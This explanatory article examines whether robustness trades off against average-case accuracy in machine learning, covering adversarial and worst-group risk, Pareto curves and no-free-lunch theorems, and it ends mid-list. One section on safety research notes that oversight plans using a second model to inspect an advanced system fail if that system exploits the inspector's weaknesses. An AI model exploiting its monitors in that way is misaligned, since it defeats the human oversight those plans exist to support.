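# Is There a Fundamental Trade-off Between Robustness and Average-Case Performance in Machine Learning?

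## What robustness, average-case performance and a fundamental trade-off mean

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer has fitted to examples. Most research on this subject centres on image classifiers, which take the pixels of a photograph and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". Developers usually judge a model by its average-case performance, meaning how well it does on average across typical inputs. Robustness is its ability to keep giving right answers under harder conditions, for example when someone tampers with the input or when the data come from somewhere new. Models trained for robustness have often been somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, and researchers disagree about whether that loss is unavoidable or due to flaws in current practice.

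### Average-case performance

The starting point is a data distribution, the source that produces inputs x together with their correct labels y. For an app that names garden birds, the distribution covers every photograph that users might send in, with common kinds of photograph counting for more than rare ones. A loss function L attaches a number to each mistake. The standard risk of a model f is its expected loss,

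E[L(f(x), y)],

where E stands for the average over pairs (x, y) from the distribution. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Standard risk is then the error rate, and the share of right answers is the model's standard accuracy, which many papers call clean accuracy. Nobody has the whole distribution to hand, so researchers estimate standard accuracy on a test set: unaltered examples from the same source as the training data, which the model did not meet in training.

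A model with 97% average accuracy can fail in very different ways. Its errors may be spread more or less at random, or they may all occur on one species of bird in one sort of light. The difference may matter a great deal to someone who deploys the model.

### Attackers, new data and neglected groups

The most studied form of robustness concerns an attacker who makes a small change to an input, an adversarial perturbation, in order to make the model err. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, defined it by first fixing the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. Robust risk is then

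E[max over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ), y)].

In the formula, the attacker first picks the most damaging allowed change to each input, and the results are then averaged, so robust risk is an average of worst cases. For images, researchers usually limit the changes with a perturbation budget, ε. A common choice lets the attacker shift each colour value of each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, which a person will hardly notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right under every change within the budget. Since nobody can try every change, published figures normally come from strong attacks, often a standard set of four called AutoAttack. These figures can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it, because a better attack may find errors that the others missed.

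Adversarial training tries to reduce robust risk directly. At each step, the training program looks for the allowed change to an input that is hardest for the current model, then adjusts the model to answer correctly on the changed input.

A model can also fail without an attacker, when it is used on data from a different source than its training data. This is called a distribution shift, and performance under it is measured by the ordinary expected loss, averaged over the new source. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected ten datasets with such shifts, including one for detecting tumours in tissue slides. An ordinarily trained model scored 93.2% on new slides from the hospitals that had supplied its training data (its in-distribution accuracy) and 70.3% on slides from another hospital (its out-of-distribution accuracy). The 23-point drop may overstate the effect of changing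 hospitals. As Koh and colleagues point out, data from a new source can also be harder for any model, and comparing scores on two different sets of slides does not separate the two causes.

One common reason for such failures is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not everywhere. According to *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026), using every predictive link, including the unstable ones, improves a model's accuracy under the conditions it was trained in, but the model must ignore the unstable links to be robust to new conditions. A model that ignores an unstable link may therefore lose accuracy wherever that link still holds.

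Robustness can also mean doing well by the worst-served group of inputs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a vivid example by pasting photographs of water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Most birds got the matching background; only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a water bird on land. An ordinary model reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. The measure here is worst-group risk,

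max over groups g of E[L(f(x), y)] within g,

and worst-group accuracy is the corresponding lowest score. Sagawa and colleagues derive the formula from a broader aim, protection against every possible mixture of the groups. The two come to the same thing, because the most damaging mixture is always the one that consists entirely of the worst group.

### One model's two scores, and the comparison of models

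A model's robust accuracy against an attacker can never exceed its standard accuracy, because the attacker can leave an input unchanged, so any input the model already gets wrong also counts as wrong under attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) expresses robust error as the sum of standard error and boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. Similarly, a model's worst-group accuracy cannot exceed its average accuracy across groups. No such rule holds between two data sources, since a model can be more accurate on new data than on data from its training source if the new data are easier.

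A gap between one model's standard and robust accuracy shows that the model is vulnerable, but it isn't evidence of a trade-off, because it would exist even if robustness didn't reduce standard accuracy. The trade-off appears only when models are compared and the one with the best robust accuracy has lower standard accuracy than the best ordinary one. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, complains that papers on robust models almost always leave this comparison out. His own comparison covers CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes. The most robust model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary model classified 99.5% of unaltered images correctly. By this comparison, the loss in standard accuracy is about 6 points, rather than the 18 points between the robust model's own two scores, and part of the 6 points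 may come from design differences unrelated to robustness.

Three invented models illustrate the trade-off. Model A has a standard accuracy of 96% and a robust accuracy of 2%, Model B has 88% and 60%, and Model C has 84% and 50%. Nobody has a reason to use C, because B beats it on both measures. Moving from A to B gains 58 points of robust accuracy but loses 8 points of standard accuracy. On a chart with standard accuracy on the horizontal axis and robust accuracy on the vertical axis, a line through A and B slopes downwards to the right. A line like this, through the models that no other model beats on both measures, is called the trade-off curve, or Pareto curve.

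Experiments can overstate the trade-off if they rely on models like C. Someone who had only A and C would wrongly conclude that robustness requires giving up 12 points of standard accuracy, when B is more robust than C and gives up less. A model better than B may also be possible. If a laboratory built one with 96% standard and 60% robust accuracy, we would no longer have to choose between A's standard accuracy and B's robustness.

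The curve through existing models is therefore distinct from the best curve that any model could reach. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) makes this distinction and uses "fundamental" only for the limit that remains even with infinite data and computing power. In linear regression, where the model predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs, mathematicians can calculate that limit. They find the model that minimises a weighted mix of standard and robust risk, then vary the weight to trace the curve, as *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) does. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs well enough to calculate the limit for them.

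### Inherent, resource and method trade-offs

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known classifier was open to attack: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They were explaining the lack of robust models, not the loss of average-case performance that comes with robustness, but the same possible explanations apply to both.

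An inherent trade-off lies in the task itself and would remain even with unlimited data, computation and ingenuity. To show that a trade-off is inherent, one must prove that no rule can score well on both measures for a stated distribution and set of alterations. This is a narrower claim than the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns performance across all possible distributions. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives such a proof for an artificial task, in which any classifier with at least 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. Extending the conclusion to photographs would also require showing that they share the relevant structure.

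A single classifier that matched the best models in both robustness and average-case performance would refute an inherent trade-off for its task, and some researchers think human vision already does this. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, observe that attackers are normally limited to changes too small for people to see, so human viewers are both accurate and robust. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models exploit fragile features that human vision ignores. If so, human vision does not match the best models on both measures.

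A resource trade-off appears because data, model size or computation is limited. It is recognisable because it shrinks as the scarce resource grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as they added labelled images. A proof can also support this explanation by showing that an accurate and robust rule exists but takes far more examples or computing time to find than an ordinary one.

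A method trade-off comes from the way people currently train models. The direct evidence for one would be a new method that raises robust accuracy without lowering standard accuracy, using the same data, model size and computation. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) instead looked for an inherent conflict in the data by measuring how far apart images of different classes are in four datasets. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set differs by 0.212 of the brightness range in at least one colour value, about seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. An attacker within that budget cannot move one image close to the other, so some rule could classify all these images correctly under attack. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to find such a rule to current training methods. Their measurement is good evidence against an inherent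 conflict on the images they checked, but weaker evidence for a method trade-off, because finding the rule may take far more data or computing power.

A measured drop in average-case performance can have several causes, although Bubeck and colleagues treat their four possibilities as mutually exclusive. Of six lost points, one might be inherent, three might disappear with more data and two with a better method, so it is often useful to ask how much of the drop is fundamental. Ten years of failing to build a model that does as well as desired on both measures cannot settle this, because that failure is consistent with all three explanations.

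### Which changes count

The answer also depends on what the attacker may do. Standard and robust accuracy are the same when the attacker's budget is zero. They must conflict when the budget is large enough to turn any picture into any other, because only a model that always gives the same answer is then stable. Disputes concern the budgets in between, where the size of the trade-off depends on the budget. In Bunzel's comparison, robust CIFAR-10 models fell short of the best ordinary model by 12.0 points on average under the 8/255 budget, and by 7.7 points under a weaker one that limits the total size of the change.

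Altering an input can change its correct label, and definitions of robustness handle this differently. The usual definition counts the original label as correct whatever the attacker has done. Others require the label that fits the altered input, or only that the model's answer stay the same. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) separates perturbations that change the true class from those that don't, and warns that mixing up definitions of robustness produces contradictions that are only apparent.

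A toy example by Zhang and colleagues shows that a trade-off can depend on how robust accuracy is defined. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches between negative and positive every time the number grows by ε. The Bayes-optimal classifier, the rule with the highest possible standard accuracy, makes no errors on unaltered inputs. Under attack it gets every input wrong, because a neighbouring band is always within reach. A rule that always answers "positive" is right half the time with or without the attacker, so it has higher robust accuracy but lower standard accuracy. This is a perfect trade-off under the usual definition, which judges answers by the original input's label. But the attacker succeeds by moving inputs into bands where the other label is correct. If answers are judged by the altered input's label instead, the Bayes-optimal classifier makes no errors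 under attack either, and the trade-off disappears. When assessing a proof of an inherent trade-off, it therefore matters whether the attacker changes the correct label or only the model's answer.

Protection against one sort of change also doesn't guarantee protection against another. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a defence against one class of attacks sometimes makes a model more vulnerable to others. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one method had slightly better worst-group accuracy than its rivals on the bird images, but that accuracy dropped by about 34.7% when the mix of species within the rare group changed. Tsipras and colleagues say the choice of allowed perturbations depends on the domain, and that choice has to be made before judging any loss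 in average-case performance.

### Why safety researchers follow the question

AI safety researchers worry that average skill will keep outpacing worst-case reliability. The nonprofit FAR.AI explained the concern in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for controlling an advanced system rely on a second model to grade or inspect it, and these plans fail if the first system can exploit the second one's weaknesses. High skill alone may not remove those weaknesses. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent that beat a superhuman Go program in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computation used to train the program. They describe a "robustness tax" on accuracy, and expect the gap between skill and robustness to widen if robustness improves more slowly as models grow.

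More recently, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for everyday reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they tested 15 models, released over two years, as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which they scored on measures such as consistency across repeated runs and tolerance of reworded instructions. They did not test deliberate attacks. Reliability could lag in this way even if improving it never reduces accuracy, since developers may simply have put less work into it.

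## The argument that no model can do well on every data distribution

The most general argument for an unavoidable trade-off does not depend on any particular attacker, dataset or training method. No model can be accurate on every possible data distribution. According to this argument, a model that does well on typical data must therefore do worse on other data, for instance the altered or unfamiliar data that matter for robustness. The premise is a mathematical fact, but the conclusion about robustness needs further assumptions.

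### Two distributions with opposite labels

Consider a classifier that sorts photographs into "water bird" and "land bird", and two data distributions made up of the same photographs in the same proportions. The second distribution has every label switched. The classifier gives one answer to each photograph, and that answer is right under one distribution and wrong under the other. Its two accuracies therefore have a fixed sum:

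accuracy on the first distribution + accuracy on the second = 100%.

A classifier that scores 97% on the first distribution scores 3% on the second. (With more than two labels, an answer can be wrong under both distributions, so the two accuracies add up to at most 100%.) No amount of data or computing power changes this, so the trade-off between these two distributions is inherent.

So far the argument applies only to a finished classifier, not to a learner, which is the procedure that turns labelled training examples into a classifier. A learner is given some of the labels. If these two distributions were the only possibilities, one labelled photograph of an obvious duck would show which of them the data came from, and the learner could return a good classifier either way. Extending the argument to learners requires distributions that give all the training examples the same labels but label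 the rest differently.

### Wolpert's theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, considered every possible way of labelling the inputs. Suppose there are finitely many inputs and two labels, and let a labelling f assign the correct label to each input. The learner trains on some of the inputs, and its score counts only the inputs outside the training set. Then, for every learner,

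average over all f of (accuracy on unseen inputs) = 50%,

where each labelling has equal weight. The inputs themselves may come from any distribution, as long as the training set leaves some of them out.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the result with bowls of oatmeal, and a small variation on its example shows why the result holds. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not. Someone has tried five kinds and found that the two hot ones were tasty and the three cold ones were not. Two hot kinds and one cold kind remain untried.

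One learner follows the pattern and predicts that the two hot kinds are tasty and the cold kind is not. Another learner reverses the pattern and predicts the opposite for all three. The untried bowls can be labelled in eight ways (T for tasty, N for not tasty):

| True labels (hot, hot, cold) | Right answers, following the pattern | Right answers, reversing the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| T, T, T | 2 | 1 |
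| T, T, N | 3 | 0 |
| T, N, T | 1 | 2 |
| T, N, N | 2 | 1 |
| N, T, T | 1 | 2 |
| N, T, N | 2 | 1 |
| N, N, T | 0 | 3 |
| N, N, N | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Each learner gets all three answers right on one labelling, two right on three labellings, one right on three and none right on one, so its average accuracy is 50%. Any other set of three predictions gives the same counts, because exactly one labelling matches all three predictions, three labellings match two of them, and so on. With u unseen inputs, a learner gets exactly k right on "u choose k" of the labellings, whatever it predicts.

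The five known labels do not help, since all eight continuations are consistent with them. The first five bowls could have turned out in 32 ways, each of which leaves eight continuations with an average score of 50%, so the average over all 256 labellings is also 50%.

The theorem covers every procedure that turns data into predictions, including perverse ones. Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, in which they hold back part of the training data and keep the method that best predicts the held-back part. Wolpert compared this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the method that predicts it worst. Averaged over all labellings, the two do equally well on unseen inputs. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) accepts that hardly any scientist would choose anti-cross-validation, and that it is difficult to construct labellings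 on which it wins. But the theorem guarantees that there are "as many" of these labellings as ones on which cross-validation wins, once each is weighted by the size of the win.

The result depends on three conditions. First, the score leaves out the training inputs. Otherwise, a learner that remembered their labels would beat one that did not. Second, the score counts right and wrong answers, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the result can fail for other measures of error. Third, every labelling has equal weight, including the great majority that follow no simple pattern. Wolpert describes this equal weighting as a mathematical tool and does not recommend it as a belief about the world. How well a learner does in practice depends on how closely it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on.

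### A worst-case version

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, prove a theorem of the same name that reaches a different conclusion. Take any learner for a task with two labels, and give it m training examples, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a data distribution for which both of these statements are true:

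- Some rule classifies every input correctly.
- With probability at least 1/7 over the choice of training examples, the learner returns a classifier with an error rate of at least 1/8.

The first statement rules out tasks that are impossible for every learner. For example, a learner that ignored the data and always returned the correct rule would succeed at this one. The theorem therefore means that every learner fails at some task that a different learner can do. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises the theorem in a computer-checked proof.

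The proof is short, and Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory*, a set of lecture notes, gives a particularly simple form of it. Pick 2m inputs, make them equally likely, and label each one by tossing a fair coin. The training set covers at most m of them, so a fresh input is unseen at least half the time. On an unseen input the learner is wrong with probability 1/2, because that input's coin toss is independent of everything in the training data. The expected error rate is therefore at least

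1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

This figure is an average over all the labellings the coin could produce. On at least one of them, the expected error must be 1/4 or more, since otherwise the average would be lower. That labelling, together with the 2m equally likely inputs, gives the distribution needed to prove the theorem.

The last step is to turn an expected error of 1/4 into a statement about probability. Let p be the probability that the error rate is at least 1/8. The error rate is at most 1 in those cases and below 1/8 in the others, so the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For this bound to reach 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

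Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David do the coin's work by pairing labellings that differ on just one unseen input. Both members of a pair produce the same training data, so the learner gives the same answer for both and is wrong about that input in exactly one. This is the opposite-labels argument again, applied to one input at a time. (A later theorem called "No Free Robustness", which concerns learning from limited data, borrows the technique.)

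The bound of 1/4 allows the learner to train on up to half of the possible inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David generalise it in an exercise. If there are at least k times as many possible inputs as training examples, some distribution gives the learner an expected error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k), which is 45% for k = 10 and 49.5% for k = 100. There are vastly more possible photographs than examples in any training set, so an image classifier's worst-case expected error is practically 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

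The bad distribution is chosen after the learner and the number of training examples are fixed, so it can depend on both. *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2024) points out that there need not be any single distribution on which a learner fails no matter how many examples it gets. With more examples, the learner may do well on the old distribution, but by the theorem there is then another on which it fails.

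### Equal on average, or failing somewhere

The two theorems differ in what they allow. Suppose there were only three tasks, and one learner scored 90%, 90% and 40% on them while another scored 80%, 50% and 30%. Both do badly on at least one task, as the textbook theorem requires, but the first learner is better on all three. If their average scores had to be equal, a learner that did better on one task would have to do worse on another.

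Sterkenburg and Grünwald favour the weaker claim that no learner succeeds in every situation where some learner can, because this claim does not require all labellings to have equal weight. They also describe Belot's results for the related problem of predicting a sequence, where for every learner there is another that does well in all the same situations and some others, so no learner is best.

The difference matters for robustness because only the equal-average theorem describes a trade-off, in which better performance on some distributions means worse performance on others. The textbook theorem implies that a model with excellent standard accuracy has a weakness on some distribution, but not that the accuracy caused the weakness or that a less accurate model would avoid it.

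### The inference to robustness

The idea that a method pays for doing well on some problems is best known from a separate result about optimisation. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) showed that methods of searching for the best value of a function perform equally when averaged over all possible functions, so a method that does well on some functions "necessarily pays for that with degraded performance" on the rest. The name "no free lunch" is also used for results that involve no such average. For example, *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2019) proved that an attacker can fool any classifier with high probability if the data meet certain mathematical conditions and the attacker's changes slightly exceed the natural noise. That theorem is about particular kinds of distribution, so it needs to be assessed separately.

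The argument from Wolpert's learning theorem to a robustness trade-off can be written out as follows:

1. Altering the inputs turns the original data distribution into a second one, and a model's robust accuracy is its accuracy on the second.
2. Averaged over all possible distributions, every learner is equally accurate.
3. A learner with above-average accuracy on the original distribution must therefore have below-average accuracy over all the others taken together.
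4. The altered distribution is one of those on which the learner loses accuracy.
5. So a learner that is more accurate on typical data is less accurate on altered data.

Liu makes the connection in premise 1, reading the no-free-lunch theorem as a statement about perturbations that shift the data distribution. But Liu does not conclude that the trade-off is universal, and derives a formula that shows when it appears. Let A be a model's standard accuracy, S the share of its answers that stay the same when a given perturbation hits the inputs, and R its accuracy on the perturbed inputs, judged by the original labels. In the simplest case, where neither the data nor the model favours any class,

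R = A(2S − 1) + (1 − S).

If the perturbation changes every answer, S is 0 and R equals 1 − A. With two labels, this is the opposite-labels case, and each point gained in standard accuracy lowers accuracy under perturbation by a point. If 90% of answers stay the same, R equals 0.8A + 0.1, so accuracy under perturbation rises with standard accuracy. The relationship changes direction at S = 1/2. The formula describes a fixed perturbation, such as a known kind of noise, so it does not directly cover an attacker who tailors each change to the model.

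Such an attacker also complicates premise 1. Two models generally face different altered distributions, so their robust accuracies are not measured on the same distribution.

Premise 2 is Wolpert's theorem if "accurate" refers to unseen inputs and all labellings have equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no justification for that weighting. Premise 3 follows from premise 2 by arithmetic. In the oatmeal example, the learner that follows the pattern gets all three answers right on one labelling, which leaves it with 9 out of 21 (43%) on the other seven.

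Premise 4 does not follow from the theorem. The 43% is an average of very different scores, since the learner gets two of three right on some of the seven labellings and none on another. Wolpert's theorem fixes the total loss but not where it occurs. To show that it occurs on altered photographs, we would need to know how their correct labels relate to those of ordinary photographs, and whether the rules that work for one also work for the other.

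## Why no-free-lunch theorems do not settle the practical question

The argument from Wolpert's theorem to a robustness trade-off gives every labelling equal weight and assumes that a learner's worse performance falls on altered or unfamiliar inputs. Measurements of real datasets count against equal weighting. The worse performance need not fall on unfamiliar inputs, because one rule can be best for both ordinary and unfamiliar data.

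### Most labellings have no pattern

Here, a labelling has a pattern if a short description can replace the full list of labels. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) illustrates this with strings of digits. "One million ones" briefly describes a very long string, while a description of a million coin tosses would probably need about a million bits.

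Most labellings have no short description, because there are too few short programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to give each of 1,000 inputs one of two labels, but fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ programs of 900 bits or less. So at most one labelling in 2⁹⁹ has a description at least a tenth shorter than the full list of labels. An average that weights all labellings equally is in effect an average over coin tosses, where past results don't help predict later ones. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

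Wolpert agreed that real problems are not like this, but argued that as many weightings of the possible problems favour one learner as favour another. Anyone who prefers a learner therefore has to justify the weighting that favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that counting all weightings equally repeats the original assumption, applied to weightings instead of problems, and that Wolpert has to justify it too. Mathematics alone cannot settle this dispute. For practical purposes, checking whether the datasets people work with look like coin tosses is more useful.

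### Patterns in real data, and in what networks learn

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, tested how far real datasets can be compressed. They began with two public datasets and bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program. A collection of Amazon reviews shrank to 393.2 MB, including the software needed to unpack it, but only to 836.7 MB after random shuffling. A collection of recorded speech shrank to 8.36 GB, and to 9.69 GB after shuffling. If all possible files of the original size were equally likely, the chance of compressing either dataset this far would be less than 1 in 10 to the power of a billion.

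These datasets consist of inputs, however, and Wolpert's theorem is about labels. A second test therefore compressed the labels alone. The researchers trained neural networks, the layered models behind most image classifiers and language models, to give a probability to each possible label of an input. A coding scheme then spends

log₂(1/p) bits

on a correct label to which the network gave probability p. A label with probability 90% costs about 0.15 bits, and one with probability 1% costs 6.6 bits. Without a network, a label from ten equally common classes costs 3.3 bits. The researchers also counted the size of the compressed network and about 2.5 KB of code. Even so, the total was well below the cost of listing the labels for CIFAR-10, for its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and for most of the data tables they tried. They had balanced the classes in the tables so that one very common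 label could not account for the saving.

Patterns in the labels help only if a learner's inductive bias suits them. To find out how specialised that bias is, Goldblum and colleagues turned tables about matters such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, with one pixel for each feature. They then trained a convolutional network, a design meant for photographs that looks for local patterns among neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels had no special relationship in these images, but the network still did well on new rows of the tables. A theorem helps to explain why. If a rule has a description of K bits and fits n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

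error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a 2,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and δ = 1%, the last term is about 8 percentage points. On the tables, the bound was close to the error the researchers measured, so the network succeeded mostly because the rules it learned were short.

They found a similar bias in language models. The probability GPT-3 gave a number sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for producing it grew longer. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i produces 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. Untrained GPT-2 networks with random settings also produced simple strings of 0s and 1s more often than chance would, but on strings of 100 digits the effect was tiny. Uniformly random strings had an average complexity of 98.36, compared with 98.00 for strings from the smallest GPT-2 network before training and 60.81 after it. Nearly all of the bias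 in that comparison came from training on text, so it is only weak evidence that the network's design favours simple data.

Goldblum and colleagues ran another experiment that bears directly on trade-offs. GoogLeNet, a small image network, does better on the CIFAR datasets, while the larger ViT-B/16 does better on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. The researchers mixed the two networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the larger network.

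| Learner | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Both combined | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination nearly removes the apparent conflict in the first two rows between good results on small datasets and good results on large ones. It still loses 3 points on CIFAR-100, but a version with a different large network removed that loss too. However, the researchers fitted the mixture separately for each dataset. A robust classifier has a harder task because it must handle both ordinary and altered inputs with the same settings.

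### Simplicity is an assumption too

Lattimore and Hutter propose replacing equal weights with ones that roughly halve for each extra bit of complexity. They call this bias universal because it favours structured problems over random ones without favouring any particular kind of structure. Under these weights, some learner does better than 50% on unseen inputs. They admit that this result is "extremely weak". It covers a case where only a fixed number of inputs remain unseen, and the gain in the proof comes from a single labelling that gives every input the same label.

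Their other result is stronger and does not depend on the weights. It concerns a learner that always picks the simplest labelling consistent with its training examples. Suppose the true labelling has a complexity of K bits, and the m training examples are a small random selection from a large set of inputs that is itself easy to describe. The learner's error rate on the remaining inputs is then at most about

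2K / m,

which is 5% for a 5,000-bit labelling and 200,000 examples. No computer can run this learner exactly, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. But the result shows that one learner could in principle do well on every sufficiently simple problem.

Critics object that simplicity depends on the programming language, since any labelling has a very short program in some language. Switching between two languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for large datasets and ordinary languages, but the data don't determine which languages are ordinary. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) therefore treats a preference for simple rules as a substantive assumption about the problem. It likewise argues that compression bounds like the one for the convolutional network are informative only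 if the rules that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen language.

Hutter has since moved towards this view. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) accept that any weighting can be described as a simplicity bias by giving the favoured labellings the shortest codes. They propose measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner can already access, so that a rule is simple if a short program can produce it from that information.

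Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that even preferring patterns that a computer could generate is an assumption. No program can learn all of those patterns either. For any program that predicts the next digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s, another program can generate a sequence that defeats it. At each step, the second program calculates the first one's prediction and outputs a digit that the first gave a probability of at most one half.

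These objections refute the idea that simplicity justifies learning without assumptions. The argument for a robustness trade-off still fails, because equal weighting is also an assumption, and it fits real datasets badly.

### Methods that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a different reply, which needs no claim about the world in general. The no-free-lunch theorems treat a learner as a procedure that receives only data, but many standard methods also need a set of candidate rules. The user chooses these candidates based on assumptions about the problem, and the method can then be judged by how well it does with the candidates it was given.

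The simplest example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. With N candidates and n training examples, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

√(ln N / 2n).

For a million candidates and 10,000 examples, this is 2.6 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the candidate with the most training errors, gets equally close to the worst candidate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that only the first method is justified relative to the candidates. They give a similar guarantee for cross-validation, which Wolpert had considered equal to its reverse.

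This is compatible with Wolpert's theorem. If coin tosses decide the labels of a very large number of inputs, every rule in a modest set of candidates is wrong about half the time. The best candidate is hardly better than the worst, so the guarantee is true but useless. It is useful when the set contains a good rule. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) emphasises that the set must also be restrictive, because the guarantee does not extend to the set of all possible rules.

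The reply applies less well to modern image classifiers than to older methods. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, it is hard to separate the method from the set of candidates. Sterkenburg and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an experiment in which networks that classify photographs well could also fit random labels almost perfectly, so their set of candidates is hardly restrictive. The guarantee also requires the training and test examples to come from the same source, so it is a reason to expect good standard accuracy but not robustness.

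### When one rule is best for two sources

Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between problems that a learner cannot learn and altered or unfamiliar test inputs on which a trained model fails. Robustness research studies the second, for a limited set of changes such as slides from another hospital or pixel changes of up to 8/255. These changes are nothing like a random sample of all possible distributions. In Wolpert's average, the label of one photograph gives no information about the label of an almost identical one. The usual definition of robust accuracy assumes the opposite, since it counts the original label as correct after the alteration.

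For many changes of source, it is possible to show that no inherent trade-off exists. Suppose two sources contain the same inputs in different proportions, but the probability of each label, given the input, is the same in both. The accuracy of a rule f on either source is

sum over inputs x of (share of x in the source) × (probability that f(x) is the right label for x).

The two sources differ only in how often each input occurs. Whatever those frequencies are, accuracy is highest when the classifier gives each input its most probable label, so one Bayes-optimal classifier is best for both sources. This holds even when some inputs occur in only one source, because the labels it gives them don't affect its accuracy on the other.

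Accuracy may still drop sharply when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a rule that always gives the best possible answer is right for 95% of clear photographs and 60% of blurred ones. It scores 91.5% on a source with 90% clear photographs, but only 67% on a source with 20%. No other rule would do better on the second source, so giving up accuracy on the first would gain nothing.

### How two sources can conflict

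A model may be too limited to express the shared rule. Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 3, and the correct label is positive between 1 and 2 and negative elsewhere. One source covers 0 to 1.5 evenly, and another covers 1.5 to 3. A model with a single cut-off can use the rule "positive above 1", which is always right on the first source but only a third of the time on the second. "Positive below 2" has the reverse scores. A model with two cut-offs can be perfect on both, so the conflict is a resource trade-off.

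Limited data can also stop a learner from finding the shared rule. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with 16 inputs, the four-digit strings of 0s and 1s, where the correct label is the first digit. If the training set consists of the eight strings that begin with 0, every label is 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight strings. Random training examples would probably have revealed the correct rule, which labels all 16 strings correctly. A real conflict arises when labels are expensive and a developer has to divide a fixed number of them between two sources, because improving accuracy on one may then reduce accuracy on the other.

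More data and larger models do not help if the same input needs different answers in the two sources. The opposite-labels case, in which a classifier's two accuracies always add up to 100%, is an extreme example. A milder one is a photograph of fried potato sticks, which British users label "chips" and American users label "fries", so a classifier that sees only the photograph will give the wrong label for at least one group.

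Extra context can remove this conflict. Let z be a marker that shows which source an input came from, and let f be the correct rule for the first source. The classifier can then

- answer f(x) if z = 1,
- answer with the other label if z = 2.

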